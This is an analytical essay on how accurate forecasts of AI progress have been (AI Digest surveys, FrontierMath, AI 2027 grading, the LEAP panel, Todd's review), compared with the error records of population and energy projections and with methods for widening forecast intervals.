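The survey's starting value for revenue, $4.7 billion, included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion if the survey had started from $6.4 billion. This correction removes nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

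Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025, which would be lower, instead of the annualised figure. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the yearly total, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

A wrong starting figure is a simple case of shared error, and one that checking the figure can remove.

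### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median for FrontierMath, which looks like one of the survey's best forecasts, combines two groups of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The outcome was 40.7%, so the two medians were roughly 10% and 50%.

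The combined median therefore depended on when people answered. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), 138 of the ranked respondents answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered after. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its forecast for FrontierMath would have been its worst for any benchmark. The timing also affected individual rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but eighth among those who answered before the announcement.

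Respondents were right to raise their forecasts, which removed about two thirds of the error, but they raised them by about 40 points when 30 would have been enough. One possible reason is that the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI, which decided the final result, never measured more than 18.7% for o3. Epoch AI's reviewer also forecast too high a score. In May 2025 he expected it to pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

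A longer upper tail would have been the better remedy for the early group, as it would have been for the MATH forecasts before Minerva. Nobody could have known that the jump would come within weeks, but the benchmark was less than two months old, so forecasts for it should have allowed for a jump.

### Yes-or-no questions about risk

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework.

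The average squared gap between those three probabilities and the outcomes is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. The weapons question accounts for most of that error, and its resolution is debatable. In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it rated those risks, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question as ambiguous. Without that question, the average is 0.14. Two or three questions are too few to determine whether respondents were well calibrated.

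### Overconfidence that shows before the outcome is known

Sometimes it is possible to tell that forecasters' intervals are too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals for quantities. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) points out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that, whatever the answer is, at most half of the respondents' intervals can contain it.

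Suppose 100 people each gave a 90% interval. If the intervals were the right width, they would contain the outcome 90% of the time on average. But no possible outcome falls inside more than 50 of them, so their average chance of being right can't exceed 50%. The group must be overconfident, but this doesn't show which members are, because half could have excellent intervals if the other half are all wrong. It also doesn't show whether the group is biased, because the centre of its forecasts might still be correct.

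Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expect artificial general intelligence soon and among those who think language models will never be useful. The AI Digest respondents did much better. On three of the five benchmarks, at least 85% of their intervals contained the actual outcome. They were forecasting only a year ahead and the organisers had given them recent scores to start from, whereas Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead. The shorter horizon, the recent scores or the different audiences could explain the gap.

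### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario describes a single course of events and doesn't state an interval. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario includes many dated numbers, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened.

For each number, the AI Futures Project estimated a *pace of progress*. A pace of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October, six months after publication. By this simple calculation, the pace was one third.

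The AI Futures Project then combined the paces into one figure of about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, so the project grouped the predictions by subject to keep computing power from dominating. Different ways of averaging the groups gave 58–66%. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

Results for individual subjects also varied widely around the overall figure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the scenario's 85%. METR's time horizon for 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's originally published graph, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of AI research was behind schedule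 mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, so that part of the shortfall came from an error about conditions when the forecast was made.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

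A pace below 1 doesn't show that the forecasters were biased, because the scenario was never their median. Kokotajlo's median was a year later. The scenario's takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Adding a year makes that 33 and 45 months, which corresponds to a pace of 64–73%. Progress in 2025 was about as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied, and faster than implied by his co-author Eli Lifland's median of 2031 for AI that matches top human experts. These comparisons are rough, because progress need not be steady.

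We can't judge the width of anyone's forecast from the scenario either. Two forecasters could give the same scenario but have different intervals, so an outcome at 65% of the predicted pace could be well inside one interval and far outside the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether reality would be closest to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario, and reported that experts gave the slow one a 28% chance. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, objected that this was the chance of the slow scenario being the best match, not the chance of it coming true. The institute agreed to correct its report. Three detailed scenarios can't cover everything that might happen, so one of them can be much more likely to be the closest match than to happen as described.

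### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so careless answers are unlikely to explain their errors. It also finds that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among experts. If "variation" means variance, the standard deviation of a pooled forecast is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's forecast.

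Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro, one of the benchmarks he uses, consists of hard contest-style programming problems.

| Measure | Panel | Todd | Actual figures so far |
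|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | At least 33% soon after the panel's survey |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

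The panel's benchmark forecasts were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro after the survey closed, which was the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference, but either score is more than double the forecast for 2026.

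FrontierMath is the clearest case of forecasts centred on the wrong value. By January 2025, the median AI Digest respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast at least seven months later and expected 32% by the end of 2026. The panellists' forecasts were lower even though they had more recent information and were predicting scores for a year later.

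The time-horizon forecasts are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists a current figure of 1.5 hours in April 2026, while Todd says a model had reached three hours that month. Both figures can be right if that model existed in April but its result was not yet public. In that case, many panellists forecast a level for December that AI had already reached.

### How Todd chose the forecasts

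Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In March 2025 he made his own statements about what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He now judges that about three of them were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of his five panel forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the other two were too low. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

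Judging most of these forecasts in October favours Todd's conclusion, because a forecast of December's record score can already be proved too low but can't be proved too high until the year ends. The same is largely true of revenue while it is growing. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks this may turn out too high, but nobody will know until the year is over. The timing can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but counting misses this early overstates how one-sided the errors will be once all the forecasts can be judged.

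The choice of subjects also matters, because benchmarks, mathematics and revenue are areas where AI has moved especially fast. The panel has also forecast robotics, security and wider economic effects. Todd himself notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

His verdict on company leaders depends on how one measures error. He writes that when leaders predicted something would take six months, someone who assumed six to 18 months would have done well. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but takes three times as long as predicted.

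A different selection of forecasts leads to the opposite conclusion. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted four as misses, all because events had not come as soon as predicted. One miss was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bold predictions with short deadlines can hardly fail except by being too early, so this list is even weaker evidence about AI forecasts in general than Todd's.

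### What Todd got wrong, and why

The largest miss in Todd's comparison is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. If the proof holds up, which could take years to confirm, the median was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". One such miss is weaker evidence than he suggests, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14.

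He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. One is that he misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%. This mistake makes almost any forecast from a low starting score too low, so it causes bias.

The other is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. If progress was going to follow one or the other, a halfway median was bound to be wrong, and only an interval that included both trends would have been sure to contain the result. The error was partly one of spread, although it looks like bias now because the faster trend continued. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

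### Which quantities were off

The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January that year, and nobody can score it fully until the year ends. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, so the scores will show whether the errors of 2025 recur. Until then, the evidence differs considerably from one quantity to another.

| Quantity | Centre of the forecasts | Width of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
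| Revenue of AI companies | Too low for 2025 and for 2026 | Too narrow for 2025 |
| Benchmarks, AI Digest respondents | About right for 2025 | About right |
| Benchmarks, LEAP panel | Much too low for 2026 | Not tested for the panel as a whole |
| Public concern about AI | Too high for 2025 | Slightly too narrow at most |

Revenue is the strongest case of bias because forecasts were too low in both years and across groups with very different views of AI. The AI Digest respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they forecast only about half of the actual figure. Even *AI 2027*, which was close on revenue for 2025, forecast that the largest company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. But both years were part of the same boom in demand, so they are closer to one observation than two.

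For benchmarks, the direction of the error depends more on who made the forecast than on what they forecast. A correction that improves the LEAP panel's forecasts would have made the AI Digest medians worse on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The poll result on public concern shows that even people who expect rapid progress can overestimate its effects, though one result can't establish that they usually do.

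Spread matters most in long-range forecasts, where it is also hardest to judge. The AI Digest intervals were close to the right width for forecasts a year ahead, except on revenue. Carlini's respondents forecast further ahead, and their intervals were clearly too narrow on at least one question. No one has yet scored a large set of intervals for AI progress five or ten years out, so the good results for 2025 don't justify using intervals of similar width for 2035.

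## How demographers measure and project forecast error

Unlike AI forecasters, demographers have a long record to learn from. They have scored thousands of population forecasts, some over 40 years, and used the errors to set the width of the ranges in new forecasts. The size of those errors has been much more stable than their direction.

### How a projection is built

Most official projections use the *cohort-component method*. A demographer starts with an estimate of how many people of each age and sex live in a country. To move five years ahead, she subtracts the expected deaths in each age group, adds expected net migration and moves the survivors up an age group. She estimates births from the number of women of childbearing age and the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. She then repeats these steps for the next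 five years.

The U.S. National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world population forecasts, notes that errors compound very little over roughly the first 25 years. Most of the women who will be of childbearing age in that period are already alive, so the main unknown is how many children each will have. After that, the number of potential mothers is also uncertain.

Even the starting population can be wrong. *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s*, an appendix to the review, compares UN, World Bank and US Census Bureau forecasts with the UN's later estimates. The starting figures for individual countries were off by about 3% on average. Those errors alone explained 55% of the variance in the errors of five-year projections, but only 12% at 30 years. The AI Digest respondents who started from outdated figures for Cybench and revenue had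 the same problem, and in a one-year forecast other errors have little time to become larger than the starting error.

### Why high and low variants are not intervals

Forecasters often publish a high and a low *variant* beside their medium projection. The range between the variants has no stated probability, although they look like the ends of an interval. Forecasters who use these variants also assume that all errors move together.

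The US Census Bureau's highest series combined high fertility, low mortality and high immigration, and its lowest series combined low fertility, high mortality and low immigration. In its 1992 projections for 2050, the range was ±26% for people of working age and ±27% for people aged 65 and over, but only ±3% for the ratio between them, because both groups were large in one series and small in the other. Pension planners would therefore have seen almost no uncertainty in this ratio, the number they needed most. The Social Security Administration combined high fertility with high mortality instead, which gave a wide range for the ratio and a narrow one for total population.

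The same problem arises when forecasters add up country forecasts. Suppose ten countries of equal size each have a 95% interval of ±20%. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the interval for the total is also ±20%. If the errors are independent, it is about ±6%, and with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair it is about ±9%. The UN calculated its high projection for the world by adding up every country's high variant, which is right only if the countries' errors are perfectly correlated.

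The National Research Council compared the UN's ranges with 95% intervals based on past errors. The table gives the full widths for projections 50 years ahead, as a percentage of the medium forecast.

| | UN high–low range | 95% interval from past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 large countries | 31% | 73% |
| Median of 10 regions | 32% | 45% |
| World | 32% | 22% |

The UN's ranges were much too narrow for countries and too wide for the world. Updating work by the demographer Nico Keilman, the National Research Council found that the UN's range for world population contained the outcome about half the time at five or ten years ahead, and almost always at 15 years or more. The ranges for regions contained the outcome under 20% of the time at five years and 40% of the time at 20 years or more.

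A forecast range can have a fairly consistent probability even if forecasters don't state one. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* reports that several studies found the Census Bureau's high and low projections typically spanned a two-thirds probability interval. Those studies assumed that birth and death rates would fluctuate about as much as they had in the past.

### Turning past errors into an interval

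Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, measured errors in the annual growth rate instead of the final population. His measure is

Δ*r* = (100/*T*) × ln[(projected final population / estimated starting population) ÷ (actual final population / actual starting population)]

where *T* is the length of the projection in years. The result is in percentage points a year, and a negative value means that the projection was too low. This puts large and small countries, and long and short projections, on the same scale. It also leaves out errors in the starting population.

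Stoto had 21 such errors for the United States, from projections that started between 1945 and 1970. Every projection from 1945 and 1950 was too low (the 1945 projection for 1975 by about 24%), and every later one was too high, so the mean error of −0.19 doesn't reflect a consistent bias towards too little growth. Forecasters failed to anticipate the baby boom, and once it had begun they didn't realise it would end.

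The starting year explained more than 95% of the variance in these errors, so the 21 errors were closer to six independent observations. Stoto therefore split each error into a part shared by all projections from the same starting year and a smaller random part. In the UN's projections for developed regions, the standard deviations of the two parts were 0.27 and 0.08. Adding their variances gives a total standard deviation of 0.28. The US record alone gave 0.52. Stoto used 0.3 as an optimistic figure and 0.5 as a pessimistic one.

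As an example, take a country of 100 million people with projected growth of 0.8% a year. After 30 years, the central forecast is

100 × e^(0.008 × 30) = 127 million.

If growth errors are roughly normal, the 80% interval for the growth rate extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side. Putting its endpoints into the same formula gives the 80% interval for population.

| Standard deviation of growth error | 80% interval for annual growth | Population after 30 years |
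|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.42% to 1.18% | 113–143 million |
| 0.5 points | 0.16% to 1.44% | 105–154 million |

Correcting for bias would shift the central forecast. The UN's projections for developing regions had a median starting-year error of −0.27 points. Adding 0.27 points to the growth rate in the example would raise the central forecast to 138 million.

This correction would have made the forecasts that followed less accurate. Forecasts from the 1970s to the 1990s overestimated growth rates at every horizon, on average across countries. Stoto had already noticed that the UN's downward bias was shrinking, and he built his US intervals around the published projection without shifting it.

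Those intervals did well. He first presented his results in 1979, and his 95% interval for the US population in 1980 was 213–229 million. The census counted 226.5 million, which was within his interval but above even the highest of the Census Bureau's 1977 projections. For 2000, his two-thirds interval was 241–280 million and his 95% interval was 224–302 million. The census counted 281 million, just above the first interval and inside the second. Two outcomes from one country can't establish that the width was right.

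### Why a calm record gives narrow intervals

The National Research Council applied a more elaborate version of this method to world population. It took the growth-rate errors from four UN forecasts made between 1973 and 1994 and modelled three sources of error: a wrong starting growth rate, a gradual drift away from the assumed path, and one-year shocks such as wars. It estimated how volatile each country was, chose correlations between countries, and ran 10,000 simulations. The 95% interval around the UN's medium projection of 8.9 billion people in 2050 ran from 7.9 to 10.9 billion.

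The National Research Council had to use judgment to set the correlations between forecast errors. The average correlation within a region was only 0.15, but it was 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Council used 0.375 for every region because upheavals like the Soviet collapse could happen elsewhere. The data contained little information about correlations between regions, but raising the assumed correlation from zero to 0.1 widened the world interval by 25–30%.

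The choice of period mattered even more for some countries. Based on US errors since 1970, the upper end of the 95% interval was 15% above the central forecast after 50 years. In an earlier forecast by Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar, which used data from across the twentieth century, it was 37% above. The interval based on errors since 1970 was less than half as wide because those years had been unusually calm in the United States. To partly correct for this, the National Research Council gave each country's own volatility a weight of 85% and the regional average a weight of 15%, which raised the US figure only to 19%.

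### How accurate projections have been

Errors in country projections grow steadily with the horizon. The table uses figures from *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s*. The last two columns assume a correct starting population, so comparing them shows whether the forecasters did better than a simple rule.

| Years ahead | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error with correct start | Continuing the last five years' growth |
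|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.8% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | +1.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 20 | +3.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 | +5.8% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

The forecasters' errors were barely smaller than the rule's at five years, but about 30% smaller at 30 years. World projections were much more accurate than country projections because many of the country errors cancelled out. The mean absolute error of the world projections was 1.4% at 25 years.

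Projections were least accurate for the Middle East and North Africa, where they were off by almost 25% on average after 25 years, partly because of wars, invasions and other upheavals. In about two dozen countries worldwide, the annual population growth rate changed suddenly by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next. Projections for these countries were no more biased than the rest, but their absolute errors were two to three times as large. A forecaster who can't predict which country will have a war, or when, should widen the interval without moving its centre.

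Accuracy has improved less than one might expect. The National Research Council cites an analysis by Nathan Keyfitz in which the UN's forecasts from the late 1960s had about two thirds as much error as those from the late 1950s. Later forecasts showed no improvement that large when compared at the same horizon. Forecasts from the 1990s looked somewhat better, but the test compared them with the UN's 1998 estimates, which may contain some of the same mistakes.

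World projections for the 1990s became less accurate, although the average error for individual countries did not grow. More of the country errors were in the same direction, so they no longer cancelled out. Fertility had fallen faster than forecasters expected, and four countries (China, Bangladesh, India and Russia) accounted for almost two thirds of the decline. As a result, all of the UN's past projections of world population in 2000 were too high, by 1% to 7%.

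A forecaster who treated that as a lasting bias and lowered the next projection to compensate would have made the projection worse. The National Research Council centred its simulations on the UN's 1998 forecast, and their median for 2030 was 8.14 billion. The United Nations (2024) puts the population in 2024 at 8.2 billion, so the world passed that median at least six years early. Another 180 million people by 2030 would put the outcome in the top quarter of the simulated distribution, though still well inside the 95% interval of 7.46–8.90 billion.

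### Simulating births and deaths

Statistical models don't need a record of old forecasts. The demographer takes past fertility and death rates and fits a *time-series model*, which describes how a quantity changes from one period to the next. She then simulates thousands of random future paths for those rates and runs each one through the cohort-component method. The range of results gives an interval for total population, or for any age group or ratio, without the contradictions of high and low variants. In a well-known 1992 example, Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter forecast US death rates by extrapolating a single index of mortality and included uncertainty about its trend.

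These intervals depend on the model as well as the data. The National Research Council gives a simple model of fertility in industrial countries in which 62.6% of the error in one period carries over to the next, while new errors have a variance of 0.063. The total variance therefore levels off at

0.063 / (1 − 0.626²) = 0.104.

This corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.63 children per woman at every forecast horizon. That interval will be too narrow at long horizons if fertility can drift away from the central path and stay there. Few developing countries had long enough records to fit such models.

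The UN now publishes probabilities based on a Bayesian model, which supplements short national records with data from other countries. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier. Such a large change may suggest that the earlier forecast was too confident but doesn't prove this, because a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 30% can reach 80% as often as three times in eight.

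### Asking experts for the range

Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, instead used discussions with experts to choose high and low values for fertility, mortality and migration in 13 regions. They intended these ranges to cover about 90% of possible futures. They then drew random paths within and beyond the ranges and calculated the population for each path.

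For 2050, their 95% interval was 8.1–11.9 billion people, with a median of 10.0 billion. It was 30% wider than the National Research Council's interval, and its centre was more than a billion higher. The UN's latest projections for 2050 fall between the two centres and well inside both intervals, so the actual 2050 population will probably not show that either interval was too narrow.

Expert ranges can be too narrow because experts are often overconfident. It is also unclear whether a range for fertility should contain its value in every year or its average over decades. For the United States, a range for the long-term average needs to be only about 60% as wide as one for single years. IIASA's simulated paths for each rate ran parallel to one another, so none contained anything like a baby boom followed by a bust.

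### Two biases that cancel in the total

Some demographic forecasts have erred in the same direction for decades. Forecasters have usually expected too little improvement in life expectancy and too many births. Sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV/AIDS spread, was an exception on life expectancy, with 20-year projections almost five years too high. One likely reason for the error in births is that demographers long assumed low fertility would return towards *replacement level*, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population stable without migration. In industrial countries, projected fertility was 1.5% too high after five years and 4.5% too high after 20.

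Biases in the projections for different age groups partly offset each other in the total population. The National Research Council found that 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. Someone who checked only the total would have missed both errors, which mattered for schools and pensions.

Births may again be falling faster than forecasters expect. The UN's 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and their figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one projected a decade earlier. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025. The UN had projected 6.2, and 4.7 in its low scenario. China's population was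 also 9.6 million below the UN's projection, a gap of only 0.7%, some of which could come from the starting estimate.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world population will peak at about 9 billion in 2056 if current trends continue, according to *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report from APN. That is close to the UN's low scenario, which peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. Their estimate deserves weight because fertility forecasts have so often been too high. But it assumes that a trend will continue, as forecasters did during the baby boom.

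### What carries over to AI

Stoto's split between starting-year error and random error applies to AI forecasts. Everyone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts within a few months of 2022, so their errors on different benchmarks share a starting year. Scoring more questions from that tournament would add much less information than scoring forecasts from other years.

Demographers also have many more partly independent cases than AI forecasters. If errors in different countries have a correlation of 0.1, then 180 countries provide about as much information as nine or ten independent ones, far more than any set of closely correlated AI benchmarks provides.

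The widths don't carry over to AI forecasts, because populations change slowly. About half the people alive in 2000 will still be alive in 2050, and an error of 0.3 percentage points in annual population growth is typical. On Stoto's scale, METR's time horizon grows by 119 percentage points a year if it doubles every seven months and by 208 if it doubles every four. Forecasters have used both doubling times, and the difference between them is about 300 times as large as a typical error in population growth.

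The National Research Council considered its record of forecast errors short, though the record covered most of the world's countries over as much as 30 years. An AI forecaster who uses only errors made since ChatGPT has a few years of data from a single boom. Demographers could tell that the United States had been calm since 1970 because they could compare that period with earlier decades. AI forecasters have no such record, so they can't tell whether recent errors are unusually large or small.

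## What energy planners learned from their own forecasts

Energy is a closer parallel to AI than population is, because it depends on technology, investment and policy, all of which can change within a few years. Energy planners can also compare decades of old forecasts with what happened. Their stated ranges were far too narrow. Many of their biases disappeared or reversed before a correction could have helped, with forecasts of solar power the main exception.

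### Outdated assumptions

*Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology in the United States. Ascher concluded that a forecaster's method mattered less than their *core assumptions*, the basic beliefs about the world that go into any method. The main source of error was *assumption drag*, his term for relying on core assumptions after they have gone out of date.

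Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, give an example of how much a forecast depends on its assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis spent several years and millions of dollars on an energy study. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, then reproduced the study's results almost exactly from some of its key inputs with a hand calculator.

Assumption drag can look like a lasting bias. If most forecasters share an outdated belief, they will err in the same direction until they give up that belief.

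### Forecasts of US energy use in 2000

Craig and colleagues looked back at forecasts of total US energy use in 2000, which turned out to be about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The table shows four of these forecasts, from the research organisation Resources for the Future, the US government, and the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
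|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| US government | Shortly before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | +95% |
| US government, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

For decades before the embargo, energy use had risen in step with the economy, and forecasters expected that to continue. Instead, the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 led Americans to use energy more efficiently. Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast six years after the embargo and assumed roughly correct energy prices, but their total for energy use was still more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type produce the right total only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The error came from the link the models assumed between prices, technology and energy use.

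The 1963 projection was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors cancelled out. Energy use grew faster than projected until 1970 and much more slowly afterwards. Someone who checked the projection in 1970 would have found it too low and raised it, which would have made the error for 2000 even larger.

Nearly all the forecasts from the 1970s that Craig and colleagues reviewed were too high, but the same change in the economy made them all wrong, so they amount to little more than one observation. Craig and colleagues also conclude that forecasters greatly underestimated their uncertainty. The physicist Amory Lovins came closest, with a scenario he designed to show that low energy use was possible. He got the total almost exactly right, but in his scenario, by 2000, energy use was falling and nuclear power had disappeared. Actual use grew by 1.7% a year during the 1990s, and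 nuclear plants were still running.

### The US government's annual outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes long-range projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* and regularly compares old editions with what happened. The latest comparison, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), covers editions since 2005. The table summarises its results for the *Reference case*, EIA's central projection.

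| Quantity | Projections compared with outcomes | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Too high | New efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic |
| Coal use and production | Too high | Cheap shale gas, later environmental rules |
| Natural gas production | Too low | Better drilling for shale gas |
| Crude oil production | Too low | Better drilling for oil in shale and similar rock |
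| Wind and solar generation | Too low | Falling costs, extended tax credits |
| Gas and coal prices | Mostly too high | Shale gas, falling demand for coal |
| Electricity prices | Close or slightly too high | Cheap gas and renewables offset other costs |
| Nuclear generation | Fairly close | – |

The EIA's projections erred in different directions for different quantities, so no single correction would fix them. The shale boom caused the errors in several rows, making projections of gas production too low and projections of gas prices and coal use too high. In some years, gas production exceeded even the EIA's alternative case for unusually plentiful oil and gas.

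Some of the bias comes from the EIA's rule that the Reference case must assume current laws stay the same and temporary policies expire on schedule. New laws have usually made the economy more energy-efficient, so the projections have usually overestimated energy use per dollar of output. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*, those projections were off by 10% on average, and 93% of them were too high. The agency knew about the problem by the 1990s, when it wrote in its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that the rule "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error".

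The rule can't explain everything, though. In another early review, EIA found that its older outlooks had mostly assumed much slower technological progress than occurred, and that estimates of the country's gas resources had risen steadily. Both are examples of assumption drag.

### Inflating the stated ranges

One remedy is to measure how often past outcomes fell far outside the stated ranges and widen new ranges to match. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) applies this method to EIA projections for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) explains the method in more detail.

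First, the analyst treats the published low and high projections as a range with a 68% chance of containing the outcome. For a normal distribution, that means one standard deviation on each side of the central projection. Then the analyst divides each error by the distance from the central projection to the end of the range on that side:

*x* = (outcome − central projection) / (distance to the end of the range on that side)

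If the central projection is 100, the range is 95 to 110 and the outcome is 125, then *x* = (125 − 100)/(110 − 100) = 2.5. If the stated ranges were right and errors were normally distributed, *x* would fall outside −3 to 3 only about once in 370 forecasts.

Far more of the EIA's errors were that large. Shlyakhter explains this by supposing that the true standard deviation is *t* times the stated one. The factor *t* is never below 1, and it varies from forecast to forecast like the upper half of a normal curve centred on 1 with standard deviation *u*. The chance of an error larger than *x* in either direction is then an average over all values of *t*:

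*S*(*x*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) × P(|*Z*| > *x*/*t*) d*t*, for *t* from 1 upwards

where *Z* is a standard normal variable and *f*(*t*) = (√(2/π)/*u*) × exp(−(*t* − 1)²/(2*u*²)). If *u* is zero, the stated ranges are right. Shlyakhter found that *u* was about 1 for measurements of physical constants and about 3 for energy and population projections. The table shows what a value of 3 implies.

| Size of error, in stated standard deviations | If the stated ranges are right | If *u* = 3 |
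|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 70% |
| More than 3 | 0.3% | 32% |
| More than 5 | Less than one in a million | 15% |

The last step is to find the interval with the desired coverage under the fitted curve. With *u* = 3, an 80% interval extends about 4.3 stated standard deviations on each side instead of 1.28, so it is 3.3 times as wide. For a projection of 100 with a stated range of 95 to 105, the 80% interval widens from 94–106 to 79–121.

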